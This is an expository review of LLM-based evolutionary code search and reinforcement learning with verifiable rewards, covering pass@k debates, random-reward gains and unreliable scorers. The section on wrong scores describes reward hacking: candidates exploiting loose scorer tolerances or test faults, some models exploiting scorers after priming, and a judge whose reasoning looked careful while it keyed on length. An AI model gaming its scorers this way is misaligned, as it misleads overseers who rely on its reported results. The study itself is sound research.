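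Much of the remaining work was repetitive. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines added to programs restored something deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. In one run, the cooling rate changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988, returned to 0.99992, and then repeated the cycle. According to the appendix, the 30 per cent includes lines that differ from the deleted ones only in a number, a comment or spacing, although Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as identical. Some of this repetition may be useful, since a line that failed in one program can work in another. But when the rest of the program is the same, scoring it again provides no new information.

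### Replaying breakthroughs and tuning numbers

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had produced a new best score in a run and sent each one to a model ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but their median score was 0.76 of the original's. The researchers conclude that the same prompt can broadly reproduce the gain with a different program.

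That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison leaves out the parent's score. In circle packing, a five-by-five grid of 25 equal circles has a total radius of 2.5, or 0.95 of the record. A packing that scored 0.76 of the record would be much worse than this grid. In one of the paper's examples, the replays scored 0.96 of the original by reverting to the parent program, so they reproduced none of the gain. A better measure would be the share of the improvement over the parent that the replays recover.

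The tuning experiment is more informative. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of a run and asked a language model once which numbers in each were worth adjusting. It typically chose six numbers per program. A standard optimiser then tried 24 settings of those numbers and left the rest of the code unchanged. Scores rose for 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers compared the tuned scores of 15 programs with the best score of the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one case, a search for well-spread points had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886.

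In these mathematical runs, the later rounds mostly did work that a numerical optimiser could have done with far fewer evaluations. The optimiser relies only on scores and never combines programs. This suggests that the late gains came from scoring, but it doesn't explain how the earlier rounds found a program worth tuning.

### Letting the model run its own tests

In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a language model works on each island throughout the search and can write and run experiments on its program before submitting it for scoring. An ablation limits what the model can learn between scores by preventing it from running experiments, while keeping the archive, the migration and the number of submissions the same.

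One task was to write rules for bin packing. The scorer used hidden test cases, but the model knew how they were generated and could make similar ones. The final rules used 3.4 to 4.5 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum with experiments and 5.5 to 6.3 per cent more without them, depending on the language model. OpenEvolve, which has a different search procedure and no such experiments, had almost the same range as the system without experiments, 5.5 to 6.1 per cent. Each figure is an average of five runs, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two systems without experiments.

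In bin packing, the experiments made a run about three to eleven times as expensive, but the version with experiments still did better at equal cost with every model. In a second task, scheduling jobs on machines, the version without experiments did better at low budgets.

A third task, finding the equation behind a set of measurements, shows how experiments help. One equation described a population whose growth rate rises and falls at a fixed frequency. With experiments, the model could test many frequencies on the data directly, and on two of three islands its first submission was correct. Without experiments, its only information about the data came from each submission's score. On one island, it began trying frequencies at submission 54 and found the right one at submission 107.

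Between these versions, Peng and colleagues changed how much feedback the model could get before each submission, but not selection or recombination. This made a larger difference than replacing the search procedure did. In the equation task, the feedback included outside facts, because the model could examine the measurements. In bin packing, the model generated the test cases itself, so the feedback consisted only of consequences.

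### An experiment that would separate them

Mixing programs can change how quickly a loop learns from its scores, but it does not itself add information about the target. Experiments can measure how much the speed changes.

Studies so far have not measured well which part of the search produces the gains. The comparison of independent and sequential sampling shows that a loop can do well without choosing parents by score, at least on these problems with a $20 budget. In ShinkaEvolve's ablation, choosing parents by score did better, but the ablation also changed whether the search builds on earlier work. CodeEvolve's ablation is the only one here that changes recombination while keeping selection, and its clearest result comes from one model on one problem, with three runs per version. The evidence for formulation and feedback is stronger than the evidence for either selection or recombination.

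A better experiment would use the same model, prompt and budget throughout, and change only which earlier programs the model sees. Six versions of the loop would be enough. To control for selection, the loop could shuffle the scores among the archived programs before choosing any, which keeps the selection rule but removes the information it depends on. The prompts would show no scores, so that the model couldn't do its own selection, and every version would return the program with the highest true score.

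| Earlier programs in the prompt | Scores used to choose them |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| One | Shuffled |
| One | True |
| Three from different family lines | Shuffled |
| Three from different family lines | True |
| Three from the same family line | True |

Comparing results from true and shuffled scores, with one program in the prompt, would measure the effect of selection without mixing. Comparing results from three unrelated programs and three related ones, with true scores, would measure the effect of mixing, because related programs have few differences to combine and the prompts are about equally long. If unrelated programs helped more than related ones with true scores but not with shuffled scores, the gain would depend on both selection and mixing, as it does in MacKay's model.

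If a child contains a part from each of two programs and scores better than both, researchers could also remove one part at a time and score the child again. If the gain came from recombination, removing either part would eliminate it. EvoTrace already stores the programs and prompts needed for this check.

Each version would need about 30 runs rather than three, or 180 in total, to tell a success rate of one in three from two in three by the usual statistical standards. CodeEvolve's best packing of 32 circles cost about $2 in model calls with the open model, so all 180 runs on that problem would cost less than $400. The experiment would need repeating on other problems, including some where the parts of a solution depend strongly on one another, because mixing should help least on those.

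## Does training on scored outputs extend what a model can do?

Some loops, unlike FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, train the model on its own scored answers. The trained model usually does better on its first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it has gained new abilities or only become more reliable at things it could already do. The answer depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets before we say it can't solve a problem.

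### How scores reach the weights

The simplest method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its answers that pass a check. Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early example, STaR, in 2022. In STaR, the model writes out its reasoning with each answer and trains on both when the answer is correct. The newly trained model then generates the answers for the next round.

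RLVR uses the failures as well. It aims to raise the model's average reward,

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum covers every possible answer y, π(y) is the model's probability of writing that answer, and r(y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y),

where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each weight. Nobody could compute this sum over all possible texts. But sampling from the model already picks each answer with probability π(y), so the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over a batch of samples gives an estimate. Researchers call this estimate the policy gradient.

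Many of the experiments below use GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each reward and then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For one success in four attempts, the division changes the earlier weights of +0.75 and −0.25 to +1.73 and −0.58.

If all four attempts fail, the average is zero, no attempt differs from it, and every weight is zero. The problem then adds nothing to the reward part of the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), who prove this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also calculate how often a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the chance is

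1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If a model solves a problem half the time, a group of eight attempts will include both correct and incorrect ones 99 per cent of the time. That falls to 8 per cent when the model's success rate is 1 per cent, and to 0.8 per cent when it is one in 1,000. STaR has the same weakness on problems the model rarely solves, because it has no text to train on when every attempt fails.

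Training on scored outputs may help a model solve problems that the base model can't. All problems share the same weights, so training on easier ones may raise the chance of success on a hard one until it starts to earn rewards too. AlphaZero's progress from random play shows that learning from scores isn't generally limited to what a system can do at the start. But AlphaZero played against itself, so every game that wasn't drawn had a winner and gave even a beginner a useful signal, whereas a language model that fails a proof 1,000 times gets no such signal from those attempts.

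### Ahead on one attempt, behind on many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made an influential case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared three Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion) with versions of the same models that other researchers had trained on mathematics by RLVR. The models made 128 to 1,024 attempts at each problem in six sets, which ranged from school exercises to competition problems.

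The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the six problem sets, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming and in math problems that include pictures.

The researchers also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through its GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on those problems and on 821 others. The table gives the percentage it solved.

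| Training steps | Practised, 1 attempt | Practised, 256 attempts | Unseen, 1 attempt | Unseen, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's first-attempt success rate rose throughout training, but the range of problems it could solve at all slowly shrank. After step 150, most of the further gain was on problems the model had practised.

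Both also happened in the earlier majority-voting example, where training made the model always right on 60 questions and always wrong on the other 40. The same thing happened to a lesser degree on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The base model solved 23 of them at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model fell behind the base model over many attempts only because its outputs were less random. They raised its sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, but it still fell behind. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions about as much probability per token as it gave the likelier of its own solutions, although they tested this on only two problems.

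A model trained on written solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. This training, called distillation, provides far more outside information than a verdict on the model's own attempts, so the difference in results between the two methods is consistent with the bits-per-episode calculation.

Yue and colleagues' data don't support their claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones. They compared six training algorithms, apparently after about 150 steps, and models trained with three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the unseen problems when given 256 attempts at each. The best led by 0.6 points, or about five problems. Only the longer GRPO run clearly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

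### Lucky guesses

A model given many attempts can also be right by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. A high pass@k score on such questions may therefore be weak evidence of reasoning.

Yue and colleagues responded by reading the models' solutions to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that a model could occasionally guess without any reasoning, they found sound solutions to five of six hard problems for the base model and four of six for the trained one.

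The checks may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors. In a problem about what a town's residents own, the model gives the sum of the ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The model used a sound method rather than guessing blindly, but a teacher would not have given the solution full marks.

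Programming problems give better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. In one stretch of about 50 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues revisited the pass@k experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and reached a different conclusion. They report that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves. According to Cai and colleagues, this result comes from measures that consider the reasoning as well as the answer. Such measures would favour trained models if base models more often reached right answers through faulty reasoning, but Yue and colleagues did not find this in the small samples they checked by hand.

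Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how a model found its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer depended on the missing part. They used RLVR to train a 3-billion-parameter model on each of 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the reasoning mattered less to the answer after training. Where it mattered very little after training, the model did about as well when trained to answer without reasoning. A higher score after RLVR therefore doesn't prove that the model reasons better, and some models improve even when the rewards are random.

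### ProRL and the problems at zero

Mingjie Liu and colleagues challenged the sharpening account in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on a broad mix of tasks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, which they regularly replaced with a newer one so that the model could keep changing without its outputs becoming less varied. They reported that the trained model solved problems on which the base model failed at every tested k, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than those in training.

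Wu and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote ProRL, retested two versions of this model along with other trained models. They allowed up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. The table counts the problems that only the trained model solved and those that only its base model solved.

| Trained model | Parameters | Only trained model solved | Only base model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 175 |
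| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. A model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts can succeed in one test and fail in the next, so both columns would contain some problems even if training had changed nothing. Chance alone would make the two columns roughly equal, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, but it could easily explain 23 against 16 or 104 against 83. Some of the 48 gains are probably luck.

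Other gains look real. On three kinds of puzzle, including one that involves colouring graphs, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of its base model at the largest number of attempts shown. On others, the base model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. ProRL solved 28 per cent of puzzles about counting animals' legs on the first attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the base model, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40 per cent and ProRL 30 per cent. ProRL therefore extended the range of problems the model could solve on a few tasks but narrowed it overall.

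Training doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues also trained one 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same mathematics dataset. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 41 per cent of the Minerva problems after reinforcement learning and 36 per cent after supervised training on written solutions. With 256 attempts, the supervised version solved 67 per cent and the reinforcement-learning version 55 per cent. The supervised version also solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six test sets, while the reinforcement-learning version solved fewer on four. Again, the method that kept or widened the model's range used solutions written outside the model.

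### An exact checker and no teacher

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) avoids several of these difficulties. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to work out a text-editing program from two examples, much as a spreadsheet fills in a column after the user types the first few entries. An interpreter then ran the program on examples the model had not seen, and only an exact match counted, so lucky answers were unlikely. No stronger model took part.

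In each round, the model wrote programs for new tasks and trained on the programs that passed, as in STaR. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one correct program before and after two rounds. The easy and hard sets had 200 tasks each, and the hard set included programs with more parts than any in training.

| Tasks | Before, 8 attempts | After, 8 attempts | Before, 64 attempts | After, 64 attempts |
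|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Training raised the share of tasks solved within eight attempts but lowered the share solved within 64. Strozzi repeated the process in four independent training runs, and the earlier model was ahead at 64 attempts in all of them. In those runs, the average gain at eight attempts fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easy tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the hard tasks.

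Varied training data did not prevent the narrowing. The loop went from collecting 2.8 different correct programs per solved task to collecting 4.1, yet the trained model covered fewer tasks.

The result comes from one model and one small programming language, with only two rounds of self-training. The "before" model had already trained on programs in that language, and the comparison doesn't show what that earlier training added. Strozzi suggests that the checker may partly cause the limit, because it rewards only correct programs that the model already finds and doesn't reward exploration.

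Strozzi also questions claims that start from a success rate of zero. Some types of program seemed impossible for the model when the test contained only three to five tasks of each type, but with more tasks the model solved between 5 and 38 per cent of them. Strozzi directs this warning at ProRL, whose main evidence for new ability was problems that went from a success rate of zero to solved. The warning applies less to the three kinds of puzzle on which ProRL kept its lead, because Wu and colleagues gave the base model at least 1,000 attempts at each question. Even then, 1,024 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

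### Thirty steps

Whether a gain counts as sharpening or as a new ability can depend entirely on the number of attempts. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about 2 times in 100,000 (0.7^30). If training raises its reliability to 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about 1 time in 5 (0.95^30).

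| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 70% per step | At 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | Almost 100% |
| 100,000 | 90% | Almost 100% |

The same change in the same model can be reported as a new ability or as sharpening, depending on how many attempts the researcher allows. With 1,000 attempts, a researcher will almost certainly see the base model fail and the trained model succeed, and may report a new ability. If the limit is 100,000, both models will probably succeed and the researcher will report sharpening.

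The difference still matters to anyone using the model. One correct answer among 100,000 is useful only to someone who can generate that many answers and has a checker to find the correct one. The trained model usually produces a correct answer within a few tries.

The example also shows how a model can learn to solve problems that give no reward. In groups of eight attempts at the 30-step problem, only about one group in 5,500 would contain a success. But the model would solve a problem with five such steps 17 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of groups would contain both successes and failures. Training on five-step problems can therefore make the model better at each step, and so at the 30-step problem, even though it has never solved that problem.

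But if one of the 30 steps needs a fact that the model doesn't have and can't guess, the chance of solving the whole problem stays at zero however reliable the other steps become. The steps in real problems also aren't independent, because a model may notice and correct a mistake or make the same one every time.

### Learning the parts and solving the whole

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this account with invented calculation systems. One works on triples of letters, where A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on up to Z for 25. To combine two triples, the model adds them letter by letter, starting again at A after Z, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The other systems use coded movements along a line, knitting instructions and the moves of a Rubik's cube.

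The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all of 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6 per cent at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent.

The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted fairly well how often it would solve the whole problem, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. This supports the explanation that getting better at the separate steps made the longer problems solvable.

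Wang and colleagues call the result a new ability, but by Yue and colleagues' standard some of it may be sharpening. In an example from Wang and colleagues' paper, a base model that gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem about once in 400 attempts. With 128 attempts, it would have a 73 per cent chance of failing every time and being counted as incapable, but with the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed on the AIME, it would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had already mastered.

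Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. If f doubles a number and g adds three, then f(g(5)) is 16, while g(f(5)) is 13. A model may be able to do both operations and still fail to apply one to the result of the other in the right order. On this view, the base model can lack the skill of combining steps, whereas in Wang and colleagues' formula, success depends on getting each step right. Both explanations may apply to the same model.

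In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the only outside help was exact scoring and the researchers' choice of practice problems, with no solutions from a stronger model. The choice of problems mattered because the researchers had already divided the long problems into steps that the model could sometimes do. For an open problem in mathematics, perhaps nobody knows what those steps are.

### A curriculum with a teacher

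Cai and colleagues give the model more direct help. They sample 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solves. A teacher model, which the paper doesn't name, writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The model trains on the solutions, then continues with RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat the process three times.

They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two years of the AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 256 attempts, the curriculum raised the share of problems solved by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed on 538 problems in total. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but, by the paper's counts, lost 38 they had previously solved. Wu and colleagues found the reverse pattern.

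The teacher wrote only 60 to 103 solutions for each model over the three rounds, but the gains agree with the earlier finding that models extend their range when they learn from a stronger model's solutions. The gains don't show whether scores alone would have had the same effect, and neither does the comparison with ordinary RLVR, because the curriculum changed both the teaching and the selection of problems.

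The base models' scores are also suspiciously low. In this test, Qwen3-8B solved no AIME problem on its first attempt, and within 256 attempts it solved 23 per cent of the 2024 problems and 12 per cent of the 2025 problems. Lee and Liang's smaller model from the same family scored 59 per cent on the 2026 AIME before they trained it. The prompt, the model version or a limit on answer length might explain the difference. If the settings held the base models back, they may have been able to solve some of the 226 problems without the training. The paper also gives two first-attempt scores for some of its trained models, such as 46 and 64 per cent for the same model on MATH500, so its gains on single attempts are uncertain.

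### From small models to frontier models

The models in these experiments have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most learned from single answers to problems with known solutions. In models of any size, including frontier models, a group of answers that all fail gives no reward signal, and small improvements in each step add up to large ones over a long task.

The size of the losses may not carry over to other models. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1 per cent of the problems that their base models had solved, while ProRL's second version lost 7 per cent. But these models differed in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models lose less.

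Frontier models may also train in ways that these experiments don't cover. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment could take models beyond their starting range. A model that can run a program, read the error message and try again receives outside information during the attempt. This makes it more likely to succeed at least once, which is enough to produce a training signal.

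Testing this would require access to a frontier model before its reinforcement learning, which companies rarely give, and it could be very expensive. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős problems don't show what reinforcement learning contributed, but they give some idea of the expense. Several of the cheaper ones cost around $200 each. At that price, 1,000 attempts by the base model at a single conjecture would cost $200,000. If one attempt succeeded, Yue and colleagues' method would count the conjecture as already within the base model's range, although hardly anyone could have afforded to find the proof that way.

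## What enters the loop when the score is wrong?

A score depends on the scorer as well as on the candidate. Suppose half the candidates are good and a yes-or-no scorer misjudges one in ten. Each verdict carries 1 bit, but only 0.53 bits are about the candidate's quality, as with the friend who misreports a coin flip. The other 0.47 bits come from the scorer's mistakes. A loop that receives only the verdict can't separate the two. The effect on the result depends on whether the mistakes are random, are biased in one direction, or come from a gap in the test that candidates can exploit.

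### Random error and the best of many scores

Suppose a loop produces 100 programs whose true quality averages 60 points, with a standard deviation of 5. Each measurement adds a random error, also with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 78 on average, but the program that earned it will have a true quality of about 69. Picking the highest score favors programs with lucky errors as well as good programs, and here luck accounts for half of the winner's lead over the average.

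Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error. The table assumes bell-shaped distributions. For comparison, the true best of the 100 programs has an average quality of 72.5.

| Measurements per program | Bits about each program's quality | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 77.7 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 72.9 | 72.2 |

A larger search makes the overstatement worse. With 10,000 programs and one measurement each, the winner's score rises to 87 and its true quality to 74, so the gap grows from 9 points to about 14.

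Gideoni and colleagues found this effect in searches for agentic scaffolds, which are programs that organise a series of language model calls to answer a question. ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system called ADAS, and independent sampling each designed scaffolds for AIME problems. Each method selected its most accurate scaffold on the 2024 competition, with three attempts at each question. The researchers then tested the selected scaffolds on the 2025 competition and compared them with a plain majority vote over five or ten answers.

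All three searches did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 problems. Their accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two competitions, while the majority vote's fell by about 5. Noise could explain the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a point takes more than 60 attempts per question, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three attempts. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points above its true accuracy.

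Independent sampling had also seemed to find better scaffolds than ShinkaEvolve. When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, that lead disappeared.

They scored every scaffold with a few attempts, then re-scored the top fifth with more, which took about half as much computation as scoring all of them thoroughly. They also chose the scaffold most likely to beat all the others in a single run, not the one with the highest average. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well on the test as a majority vote of ten, but not clearly better. The generator was unchanged, so the improvement came from better measurement.

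### Bias and gaps

Now suppose the scorer has no random error but adds 10 points to every long answer. Half the answers are long, and length is unrelated to quality, which again has a standard deviation of 5. If the loop keeps the higher-scoring half, 84 per cent of the survivors are long. If new answers inherit only their parents' length, the next selection raises the share to 99 per cent. The loop therefore picks up the scorer's bias towards length, and scoring each answer several times doesn't prevent this, because the bonus is the same every time.

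A gap is a large error that affects only a few candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score because it triggers a fault in the test. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring of 10 candidates picks such a candidate about 1 per cent of the time. This rises to about 63 per cent with 1,000 candidates and 99 per cent with 5,000, so more searching makes the result worse.

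The generator must also be able to produce a candidate that triggers the scorer's fault. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scorers in RLVR, notes that a model too weak to do this can't exploit the fault. It also cites work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting the scorer even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

Mathematical scorers can have gaps too. Suppose a circle-packing scorer tolerates overlaps of up to 0.00014 to allow for rounding errors. Each of the 26 radii can then grow by half that amount, which adds 0.0018 to their sum. That equals AlphaEvolve's improvement on the previous record, so checking a record requires a much smaller tolerance or exact arithmetic. Some searches in the AlphaEvolve study of 67 problems did exploit loose scorers.

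A fixed set of tests can turn random error into bias. Even if the cases were chosen at random, a program that happens to suit them will score well every time. Pelleriti and colleagues measured this on ten contests from AtCoder, a Japanese competitive programming site. They took the best programs from searches that had used public tests and re-scored them on AtCoder's private tests. Of 30 runs, nine improved on both sets, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and twelve showed no change on the private tests.

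The paper concludes that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, but three exceeded that level in its own counts of runs: EvoX (three of eight), OpenEvolve (three of nine) and ShinkaEvolve (two of six). GEPA overfitted in one of seven.

These counts include losses of very different sizes. Two of EvoX's three losses were 1 and 3 rating points, too small to matter. But ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points on a contest where OpenEvolve gained 1,606, and OpenEvolve lost 1,995 on another. The runs are too few and too variable to establish which system overfits most, but they do show that a large loss can occur even when the public score rises.

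### Does training settle on the simplest signal?

Li and colleagues propose a general explanation for such failures, which is that learning tends to settle on whatever part of the training signal conveys its information most efficiently. If that part is correctness, the model learns quickly and the skill carries over to other tasks, but if it is a side effect such as length, the model learns that instead.

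In their main example, the researchers trained a judge to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. By an oversight, all the correct solutions came from Google's Gemini models, which write at length, and all the incorrect ones came from Xiaomi's MiMo, which writes more tersely. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on balanced data stalled, and its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics. After the researchers mixed the sources so that length no longer predicted correctness, accuracy started to rise again.

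To define efficiency, they split the information that a signal S gives about an answer Y to a question Q:

I(Y; S | Q) = I([Y]; S | Q) + I(Y; S | [Y], Q).

Here [Y] is the category of the answer, such as correct or incorrect. The first term on the right is information about the category, and the second is information about details within it. Efficiency is the first term's share of the total. Li and colleagues argue that the judge learned length because length is a coarser distinction than correctness and so more efficient.

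The formula doesn't support this. In the faulty training data, the correct answers were the long ones, so both distinctions divided the answers into essentially the same two groups, with the same information and the same efficiency. They differed in the computation needed, because a model can detect length and style far more easily than a mathematical error. Mutual information doesn't measure this difference in usable information. Li and colleagues concede that their thesis doesn't follow from the formula alone and also relies on the observed tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first.

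If "simplest" means easiest to compute, the thesis is plausible, and the effect of rebalancing the data supports it. But the researchers give no figures for this case, and they identified the simplest signal only after the judge had learned it. For a stricter test, they could build data in which correctness and a shortcut disagree in a known share of cases, vary how hard the shortcut is to detect, and predict before training which of the two the model will learn.

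Training reward can be misleading even with an exact scorer. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained models on arithmetic puzzles with ordinary GRPO and with a variant that regularly discarded all but the strongest component of the weight changes. The models trained with ordinary GRPO earned much higher training rewards but did only marginally better on test puzzles. Much of what they learned from accurate scores apparently helped only with the training puzzles.

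### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that meaningless scores can raise a model's test results almost as much as correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| An attempt earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
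|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| It put an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The effect depended strongly on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards, but Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing from wrong or random ones, and some got worse. The effect also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the alternative rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

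Coin tosses carry no information about the answers, so the gain must have another source. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of writing Python code and then making up the output, because it could not run the code. It did this in 65 per cent of its solutions, which were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 95 per cent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or half of the gain.

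A simple prompt had a similar effect. When the researchers made the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same words lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task did 19.4 per cent better on MATH-500 than the default prompt.

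It is less obvious why random rewards would favour one habit over another, since GRPO's positive and negative weights should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that keeps updates small. When GRPO makes several updates from one batch of answers, it ignores a positive weight once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, such as 20 per cent, and a negative weight once the probability has fallen by that proportion. A probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent, since that would take it above 1, so clipping never stops its increases, but it does stop decreases below 0.72. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely tend to become more so.

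The researchers' main runs without clipping did not reproduce the gain within 650 steps. Performance in other runs without clipping rose or fell depending on the random seed, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study that found that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

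Memory is another possible source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question. From that alone, it completed 54.6 per cent of the questions word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered only 2 per cent correctly, so it had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in training.

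They then trained the same model on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards, which favour every wrong answer, quickly made the model worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains. But their experiment doesn't fully isolate memory, because long arithmetic expressions are also a different kind of problem from competition questions, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which memorised answers alone can't explain.

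*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) changed the input instead of the reward. It trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a maths problem. Final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the instruction was included. Two versions of the model also responded differently to identical answers and rewards. Information in the prompt and in the model can therefore affect the outcome of training even when the reward carries none. The studies differ in prompts, clipping and models, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of the gains as an open question.

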